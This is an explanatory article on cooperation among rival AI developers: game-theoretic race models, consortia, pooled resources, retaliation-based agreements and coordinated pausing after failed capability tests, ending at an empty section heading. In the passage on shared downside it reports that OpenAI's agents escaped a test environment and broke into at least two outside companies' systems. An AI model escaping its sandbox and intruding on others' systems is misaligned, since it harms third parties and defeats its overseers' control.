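# Cooperation among competing AI developers: consortia, pooled resources, rewards and penalties

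## What cooperation between rival AI developers is meant to achieve

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Frontier developers compete for customers, researchers and computing power, which gives each of them a reason to spend less time on testing and security than it otherwise would. Cooperation is meant to remove that reason by allowing each developer to take more care because it can expect the others to do the same.

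In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that the signatories acknowledged that no company can realistically slow down alone. Pacing here means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. It is one of the more expensive measures that rivals might agree on.

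Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). In that paper, companies cooperate if each maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defect if they let it fall. Development is responsible when most people would tolerate the risk of harm and accept the quality of the evidence used to estimate it. Companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete, just as two carmakers that both fit working brakes still compete on price and speed.

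Defection means breaking or declining a cooperative arrangement to gain an advantage over those who keep to it, as when a company promises six months of testing but releases its model after two. Free riding means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing to it, as when a company uses the safety methods its rivals publish but publishes none itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes a systematic shortfall in safety investment to free riding, and adds that the shortfall persists even where everyone recognises the common benefit.

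### Two games

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a hypothetical company that has built a very good image-recognition model but has not yet evaluated it properly in real conditions. The company fears that a competitor will reach the market first, so it releases the model and gambles that its limited in-house tests are enough. Its competitors reason the same way. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each finds it better to defect, given what it expects the others to do.

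Game theorists write such situations as tables. Suppose companies A and B can each take care or rush. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by rushing. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both rush and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both took care.

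The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Swapping the 5 and the 3 in the first table produces a stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, a company does best by taking care if it expects its rival to do the same, perhaps because it values a share in a safe industry more than winning with an unsafe system. If it expects the rival to rush, it will rush too. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, a good one in which both companies take care and a bad one in which both rush. Which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

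Askell and colleagues give a condition that shows how much the expectations matter. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's taking care. Let *a* be A's payoff when both take care, *b* when A alone does, *c* when A alone rushes and *d* when both rush. Taking care is rational for A if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the stag hunt's payoffs, the condition is *p* > 1/3, so A only needs to think it somewhat likely that B will take care. With the prisoner's dilemma's payoffs, no probability satisfies the condition, because even a company certain that its rival will take care would gain 2 by rushing. Assurance is therefore enough to solve the stag hunt, but solving the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. A fine of 3 on any company that rushes would be enough. Rushing would then yield 2 if the rival takes care and −2 if the rival rushes, while taking care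 would yield 3 and 0 in the same cases.

Writers disagree about which of the two games AI developers are playing. Axios calls their position a classic prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute the same view to those who want their own country to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. On that view, a side that races alone gets 4, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a side that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs overrate racing, whether one side races or both do, because a leader may lose its advantage to theft or sabotage and a race makes catastrophe more likely for everyone, including the winner. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for mutual racing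 to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because, on the revised numbers, racing does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. A cautious government could therefore still prefer to race. The conclusion depends more on the further claim that a country that holds back makes its rivals less likely to race.

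Whether rival developers gain from cooperating on safety also depends on the size of the danger. In the idealised race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if there were no risk of disaster, two players who always cut safety would expect 68 points each, against 59 for two who always play safe, so both would do better by cutting safety. Once the chance of losing everything passes about 13 per cent, the careful pair does better, though each player is still tempted to cut safety in every round. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related result for profit-seeking firms. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and either can be an equilibrium in between.

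Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so a developer that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year. Askell and colleagues point out that this can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. They caution that if AI advances so fast that a single lead decides the outcome, rivals may have no later chance to retaliate.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from their condition, one for each letter in it.

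High trust raises *p*, but trust is scarce at present. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that their company has to decide on precautions without knowing what standards its rivals apply. Companies could build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety or by developing benchmarks together. Trust and distrust are both self-reinforcing. For example, when one company is visibly suspicious, the others have reason to be suspicious too.

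Shared upside raises *a*, the value of mutual care. For example, a common set of tests for dangerous capabilities would let each developer catch flaws that its own staff had overlooked, and customers could compare the results.

Low exposure raises *b*, the payoff of a company that takes care alone. OpenAI's pause in its own training is an example of high exposure, since by Altman and Brockman's account it put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Rules for entering a market can reduce this disadvantage. Electronics manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so none had much to fear from a rival that kept using it. A safety standard that every AI model had to meet before sale would protect careful developers in the same way. Even small increases in *b* matter. In the stag hunt above, raising *b* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the confidence A needs from a third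 to a fifth.

Low advantage reduces *c*, the gain from rushing while others take care. If safety tests were cheap and quick to run, skipping them would save little time. Close competition raises *c*, because a small time saving may then decide who leads.

Shared downside reduces *d*, the payoff to each developer when all of them rush, and so makes rushing less attractive. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up and funded a private body to inspect their plants, because one operator's failure had damaged the whole industry. The AI industry had a milder shock in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two outside companies. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared a week after that disclosure.

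Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme simplifies reality. Companies can be more or less careful, agreements can be vague about what counts as a breach, and a company that misjudges its own system may defect without intending to. Unintended defection matters a good deal in AI because developers often cannot measure how dangerous their models are.

### What rivals can agree on

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists seven forms of collaboration between AI companies. The table orders them roughly by how much each member gives up, and adds merging whole projects at the far end. "Alignment" is the work of making AI systems act as their designers intend.

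| Form | What members do | What each gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Incident sharing | Tell one another about accidents and near misses | Some reputation |
| Sharing of methods | Exchange alignment techniques, test metrics and good practice | A lead in safety research |
| Joint testing | Design tests together and run them on one another's models | Secrecy about its models' flaws |
| Common standards | Adopt the same technical rules for safety | Freedom to set its own rules |
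| Pooled computing | Share machines for safety work | Capacity that could serve its own products |
| Joint models | Build models together for evaluation and benchmarking | Staff time and know-how |
| Conditional pause | Stop development when a model crosses an agreed threshold | Time, and perhaps its lead |
| Merged projects | Stop competing and work on one project | Independence |

Most actual cooperation is near the top of the table. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share safety information, though Felstead found very few public details of how they do so. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation the same year, but only on models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, says worry about competition law may have kept unreleased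 systems out of the evaluation. On standards, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes plans for a body run by those three companies, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the first deadlines under a separate White House accord.

The more drastic forms of cooperation are mostly proposals. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, described in the legal publication Lawfare, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and the others would pause work on similar models. All would resume once the model met defined safety thresholds. OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to AGI first.

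Forms of cooperation that require little sacrifice tend to fail in different ways from those that require a lot. A company that reports an accident loses about the same whether or not its rivals report theirs, so the main worry is free riding by companies that read others' reports without sharing their own. Companies that pause their work lose far more if one competitor continues, so the main worry is defection, and members will want proof that the others have stopped.

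### The case for competition

Cooperation between competitors is not always good. A price war is a collective action problem too, because the companies would all earn more if they kept prices up, but each gains by undercutting the rest. Customers benefit when that cooperation fails. Askell and colleagues use this example to show that the difference lies in how people outside the industry are affected, since price cuts help them and unsafe AI may harm them.

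Competition can also improve safety directly. Customers who can recognise an unsafe product pay less for it, and its maker risks lawsuits, a damaged reputation and stricter regulation. Drug companies race to market too, but there has been no general collapse in drug safety, most likely because these pressures make failures expensive for the company responsible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the value of reliable systems among the things that can keep competition from eroding safety. Speed may also be worth less than developers think, because latecomers can build on the leader's research.

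The pressures on companies to make their products safe are probably weaker in AI than in medicine. Buyers can hardly judge the safety of a complex model, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

Amodei long relied on what *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how this works in hiring. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz grants that this usually does some good, but objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to set the example, which pushes others to race too. Amodei no longer thinks investment in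 risk prevention is enough, and wants capabilities to advance more slowly.

Cooperation may also concentrate power. Altman and Brockman, who favour shared safety standards, hold that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes that a handful of companies already control the most advanced models, and argues that the country should want both competition and safety. A private group of the largest firms can leave everyone else worse off. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, objects that Project Glasswing, a consortium of 40 large companies with access to an advanced AI model, lets its members secure their systems before their rivals can. Others fear that a government-enforced slowdown would mainly protect the current leaders' profits or give China the lead. Slowing the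 development of the most advanced models might also slow safety research, because researchers learn most about aligning powerful systems by studying them.

Some cooperation would increase the danger even if it included every developer. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a deal between two developers that raises the value of both their projects and speeds up development. The deal increases the expected damage to everyone unless the developers pay a fee that reflects the added risk. An example would be two companies pooling their computing power to finish a more capable model sooner.

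## Why a race rewards cutting safety

The payoffs in the tables above are invented. Several researchers have derived payoffs from things a developer can choose or observe, such as how fast it works and how likely an accident is. Their models all include a race prize, a large benefit for whoever first reaches a decisive level of AI capability. The models differ on what tempts developers to take risks for that prize.

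### Capability, hostility and secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If one team has capability 1.4 and safety 0.9, it scores 0.5. A rival with capability 1.2 can beat it by lowering its own safety to 0.6, which brings a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

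Capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, so a high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. The hostility between teams, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. A team therefore does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* = 1.

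In the simplest case nobody knows how capable anyone is, themselves included. All teams then choose the same safety level, *q*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *qe* to it, because the AI works with probability *q* and a working AI of its own is worth *e* more than a rival's. The gain is therefore ε*qe*/µ. The cost is ε/*n*, the added risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. At equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its safety level alone, the two are equal:

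*q* = µ/(*en*),

or complete safety if the right-hand side exceeds 1. More hostility and more teams both lower *q*. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster when µ = 2.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
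| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting safety would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but if the runner-up is close, the leader has to cut safety until the runner-up no longer considers trying to win worth the danger. That happens when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

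Both results have exceptions. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if all capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk. If µ = 5, *e* = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut safety there and a weak team seldom beats four others.

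Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that revealing rivals' capabilities has opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, but learning that the race is close is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements between teams harder to reach. Developers that want to slow down together need to know whether the others have done so. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in the model of Fudenberg and Koh.

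Later theory mostly supports the claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms shift resources from safety to speed when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms. Experiments with AI players provide little evidence for or against the claim. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play races with two to five players and found no consistent effect of group size, but models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race.

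Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering *e* by building trust and sharing discoveries, and lowering *n* through mergers. The technology largely determines µ, though funders could favour research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

### Speed against the risk of disaster

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers repeat the choice over many rounds. In each round a developer plays SAFE, which costs *c* and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed *s*. A developer that always plays SAFE finishes in *W* rounds, and one that always plays UNSAFE finishes in *W*/*s*. Sales of intermediate products bring in a benefit *b* each round, which two rivals share in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first takes the prize *B*, and developers that tie split it. A developer that always plays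 UNSAFE loses everything with probability *p*<sub>r</sub>, and one that plays it half the time runs half that risk.

The analysis becomes simple when the prize is large. Han and colleagues often set *B* = 10,000, *W* = 100, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, so the prize is worth 100 per round, and *b* and *c* hardly matter. Take as the unit of payoff *B*/2*W*, which is what each of two SAFE developers earns per round. The average payoffs per round are then

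- 1 for each developer if both play SAFE,
- 0 for a SAFE developer whose rival plays UNSAFE,
- 2*s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) for an UNSAFE developer whose rival plays SAFE,
- *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) for each developer if both play UNSAFE.

The factor *s* appears because a faster developer collects the prize in fewer rounds. Two SAFE developers do better than two UNSAFE ones if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), which gives

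*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether developers will actually play SAFE is a separate matter. Han and colleagues assume a population in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safety then usually spreads if it pays more against a rival that is equally likely to play either way. Adding up the payoffs against both kinds of rival, the condition is 1 + 0 > 2*s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) + *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), or

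*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safety wins without outside help. Between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), safety is better for all the developers but loses to haste. Below 1 − 1/*s*, haste wins and also gives developers the higher average payoff. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), the thresholds are 1 − 1/1.5 ≈ 0.33 and 1 − 1/4.5 ≈ 0.78. The payoffs at four levels of risk are as follows.

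| *p*<sub>r</sub> | Both SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | Both UNSAFE | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Haste, which also pays more overall |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Haste, although mutual care pays more |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Haste, although mutual care pays more |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Care |

Han and colleagues treat everything between 0.33 and 0.78 as one dilemma, but the game changes within that range, at 1 − 1/(2*s*), or about 0.67. At 0.6 it is a prisoner's dilemma, because UNSAFE has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 0.7 it is a stag hunt. A developer certain that its rival will be careful would also be careful, because that earns 1 and rushing earns 0.9. But a developer that thinks its rival is as likely to rush as to be careful expects 0.5 from being careful and about 0.68 from rushing. A careful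 developer facing a reckless one earns nothing, even at 0.9. Assurance that rivals will be careful could be enough to keep developers careful only above about 0.67. Later versions of the model add rewards and punishments to change the payoffs.

With more than two developers, the lower threshold stays the same but the upper one rises. For *N* developers, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(*NH*<sub>N</sub>*s*), where *H*<sub>N</sub> is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With five developers and *s* = 1.5, the dilemma extends from a risk of 0.33 to 0.94, because one reckless developer is enough to deprive all the careful ones of the prize. When the prize is large, developers that begin carefully and then copy their rival's last move do not shift the thresholds. In a very long race, the prize matters little and the dilemma can reverse, so that developers stay careful at low levels of risk even though they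 would all do better by rushing.

"Better for all" here means better on average for the developers, not counting harm to the public. When Han and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster also hurts the careful rival, the large-prize thresholds did not change, because a developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. Counting harm to the public would lower the 0.33 threshold, and severe enough harm would nearly eliminate the region where haste is best.

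People respond to risk less neatly than the thresholds suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played a related two-player race, also with *s* = 1.5. Depending on the group, a winner who had always rushed had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything. In a planned comparison, the 60 and 90 per cent groups showed no significant difference in how often people rushed. Unplanned analyses linked rushing most firmly to a rival having just rushed, and less firmly to the player having fallen behind. If developers behave like these players, showing them that their rivals are being careful will reduce rushing more than telling them that the danger is greater.

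### Two countries and a shared danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research institute RAND, models a race between two identical countries. They choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will be first to build AGI. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with some probability *x* below 0.5. The first country gets *G* more than the second. If either or both accelerate, both countries suffer damage *D*, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

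Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)*G*, and costs it *D*. It pays to accelerate if

(0.5 − *x*)*G* > *D*.

If the rival accelerates, the damage occurs whether or not a country does the same. Accelerating too raises the country's chance of being first from *x* to 0.5 and does no further damage, so the country always does so.

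With *G* = 8 and *x* = 0.25, for example, accelerating against a slower rival is worth 2. If the damage is 1, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the paper's title. If the damage is 3, each country prefers to stay at the baseline as long as its rival does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs rank in the same order as those of the stag hunt.

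The bad outcome is possible in the coordination game only because a second accelerating country adds no damage. If each accelerating country added 3 in damage, joining a reckless rival would bring a country a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, so both countries would keep to the baseline whatever they expected each other to do. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that a second country adds no damage among those that future work could change. It matters a good deal because two careless projects are probably more dangerous than one.

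They also let the race run over many rounds, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in a given round and some income in the meantime. If each country fixes its pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)*G* − *D*) < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is a country's income per round when both keep to the baseline and *F* its income when it accelerates alone. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, in which the bracket with *G* and *D* comes to 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, *C* must exceed *F* by about 0.11. If the chance is 50 per cent, *C* must exceed *F* by 1. Restraint is therefore harder to keep up when AGI seems close. It is also unclear why *C* should exceed *F* at all, since a country that accelerates alone would normally have better products to sell. Threats to retaliate in later rounds can loosen the condition.

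To escape the dilemma, Abraham and colleagues argue, the United States and China would first need to agree that the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, which would turn the dilemma into a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can restrain themselves once they recognise a common danger. The two countries would then need ways to verify each other's pace, because each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. Verification would achieve little without the agreement on danger, since in a prisoner's dilemma a country accelerates even when it can see that its rival has not. Governments could also try to narrow the gap between first and second place.

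### One winner, known risk, equal rivals

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Abraham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins | One team | One developer, or those that tie | One country, though the other also benefits |
| Knowledge of the risk | Exact | Exact | Both sides agree on it |
| Rivals | Capabilities differ by chance | Identical | Identical |
| Who suffers a disaster | Every team | The careless developer | Both countries |

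The AI industry of 2026 has several leaders, rather than the single winner in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Gan names Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. A race that leaves several companies in business puts less at stake than *e* = 1 implies. Like *e*, the winner's advantage in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the loser forgoes. With five teams and µ = 2, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.2 in Armstrong and colleagues' formulas lowers the risk of disaster from 60–67 per cent to 0–22 per cent, depending on what the teams know.

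The assumption may fit a later stage better. If AI comes to automate AI research, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and developers will race if they expect that, whether or not they are right. Gan models this stage with three companies. They get through it in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months under a common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research. Gan then separates two reasons for the haste: the companies are competing for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the competition first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 69 per cent of the gap if that risk is 25 per cent.

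Those shares depend on the order in which the forces are removed, and on a choice that favours the contest. Gan set the contest's strength so that the companies would put half their computing power into capability research, which means the contest accounts for whatever the other forces cannot explain. The calculation indicates how strong the contest must be if companies race that hard, but does not measure its actual strength.

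In Gan's account, if every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. A team hurries when it learns that a rival is close, but it has no lead to win if it already has the rival's discoveries. Real releases would have a weaker effect because they come late, leave things out and reach foreign competitors.

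**Known risk.** No developer knows its *p*<sub>r</sub>. Gan uses 75 per cent, which comes from the judgement of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and 25 per cent as a lower case, without claiming that either is an estimate. Both figures refer to catastrophe in general, so they match *p*<sub>r</sub> only loosely, but with *s* = 1.5 they fall on opposite sides of Han and colleagues' lower threshold. At 75 per cent, developers rush even though they would prefer rules that stopped them from doing so, while at 25 per cent rushing is better for them. People who agree about the structure of the race can therefore disagree about whether to regulate it.

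Disagreement among developers about the risk is probably worse than shared ignorance of it. A company that puts the risk at 20 per cent will rush where one that puts it at 90 per cent would not. Because one reckless entrant can take the whole prize, the least worried company sets the pace for the rest. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* adds that caution about the technology may not prevent a race, since in a large enough market firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

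Real developers differ in money, chips and talent, and theory and experiment disagree about how such differences affect risk-taking. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state well behind its rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In the race experiment, participants tended to rush more when they were behind. The size of the gap may explain the difference, because one UNSAFE round gained a player only half a step on a careful opponent, and a player slightly behind could still hope to recover. If so, the most dangerous rival is one that is close behind, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

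Developers also differ in how many others they compete with. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates Han and colleagues' race on networks of up to about a thousand developers. Each developer races against its neighbours, adds up its payoffs and sometimes copies a neighbour that has done better. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the three regions barely change. On a scale-free network, where a few developers have very many links and most have few, safe behaviour persists over a much wider range of risks when the prize is large, which reduces the dilemma but does not remove it.

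Hubs have the most influence because they earn from many races at once, so their neighbours copy them. If a hub is reckless, its neighbours soon become reckless too and it earns less, while a careful hub keeps sharing prizes with careful neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues then forced the best-connected developers to play SAFE permanently. With a disaster risk of 0.5, well within the range where the dilemma arises, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe play among everyone else, and converting developers with fewer links added progressively less. A regulator with limited resources might therefore start with the companies that compete in the most markets.

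The finding probably applies more to the many firms that build products on frontier models than to the handful of frontier companies, which all compete with one another. It also depends on adding up a hub's payoffs from all its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the results looked much like those for equal developers. A company that has to split its chips and staff among its markets is closer to this divided-payoff version.

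## Agreements to slow down if rivals do the same

A developer that would fall too far behind by slowing down alone may be willing to slow down if its rivals do too. It can then make a conditional commitment, a promise to act in a certain way if named others verifiably do the same. Rivals can seldom rely on a court to enforce such a promise, so each keeps it mainly because it expects the others to start racing again if it cheats. The theory of repeated games shows when that expectation is enough to prevent cheating.

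### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose two companies face the same prisoner's dilemma every month. Let *T* be a company's payoff for rushing while its rival takes care, *R* its payoff when both take care and *P* its payoff when both rush. With the payoffs used earlier, *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1. A payoff next month is worth δ times as much to a company as the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Both companies start by taking care, but once either sees the other rush, it will rush every month from then on.

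A company that keeps taking care earns *R* every month, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A company that cheats earns *T* in the first month and *P* in every later one, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Taking care is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is the monthly gain from cheating, and the bottom is the fall in the cheating developer's monthly payoff once its rival retaliates. Here the fraction is 2/4, so the agreement holds if δ is at least 0.5.

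A company can retaliate only against cheating that it knows about. If cheating stays hidden for *L* months, the cheat earns *T* in each of them, and the condition becomes

δ<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is about 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven. The agreement can therefore tolerate six months of hidden cheating but not seven.

The race may also end before anyone can retaliate. If the race has a probability *h* of ending each month, the effective δ is δ(1 − *h*), because next month's payoff counts only if the race is still on. The table starts from δ = 0.9.

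| Chance that the race ends each month | Effective δ | Longest hidden cheating the agreement tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 6 months |
| 5% | 0.86 | 4 months |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3 months |
| 20% | 0.72 | 2 months |
| 30% | 0.63 | 1 month |
| 50% | 0.45 | None |

These figures are too optimistic for a race to AGI because they leave out the prize for winning. A company that cheats shortly before the finish collects its monthly 5 and also improves its chance of winning the prize.

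Companies can also mistake honest conduct for cheating. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in 1984 for cartels whose members can see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold too much, or only that demand is weak. In their model, members respond to any price below a set level with a price war of fixed length and then return to the agreed output. These price wars break out even though nobody cheats, because members would start to cheat if low prices went unpunished.

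For AI developers, the equivalent of a low price might be a sudden jump in a rival's test scores, which could come from a breach of the agreement or from a good idea. Suppose that honest companies suffer a false alarm in 5 per cent of months, and that they always notice real cheating after one month. If any alarm ends cooperation for good, the agreement is worth a steady 2.4 a month to each company, instead of 3. If companies respond to an alarm by rushing for two months and then go back to working carefully, the agreement is worth 2.8, and a company that cheats still ends up worse off. One month of rushing would not be enough to deter cheating.

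Retaliation does more harm in AI than in a cartel. If frontier developers retaliated by rushing for two months, they would expose everyone to the danger the agreement is meant to reduce. Accurate information about rivals is therefore valuable, because it lets developers catch cheating sooner and avoid needless retaliation.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

Companies that agree to go slowly have to define "slowly". Alaga and Schuett's five-step scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) avoids this difficulty by tying the pause to a test result.

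1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, which may include training the model further or releasing it.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Developers investigate the capability and put precautions in place.
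5. They resume work once they meet defined safety thresholds.

Notifying the other companies changes the incentives. A company that stops after finding a danger in its own model would normally lose time to competitors that may be about to build the same capability, but it keeps its place if they all stop too.

A company that expects its model to fail may still be tempted to test late or choose easy tests. Developers also have to agree on what counts as related work, because a rival that defines it narrowly will have little to pause. A company far behind the leaders might welcome an alarm, since it has no similar model to pause and can use the time to catch up.

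Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes developers comply.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore it when its lead is at stake |
| Agreement | A pact that sets the conditions in advance | Members have to detect breaches themselves |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every member's models, and all pause if any model fails | The auditor needs deep access to rival companies |
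| Legal duty | A law requires both the tests and the pause | Legislation is slow and stops at the border |

Of the three versions that don't rely on a law, the shared auditor best fits the conditions for lasting cooperation. An auditor with enough access learns of a failed test quickly, which limits how long cheating can stay hidden. It also applies the same tests to every company, which should reduce false alarms. However, competition law may prevent such an arrangement because rivals would be agreeing to restrict what they produce.

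### What developers have promised

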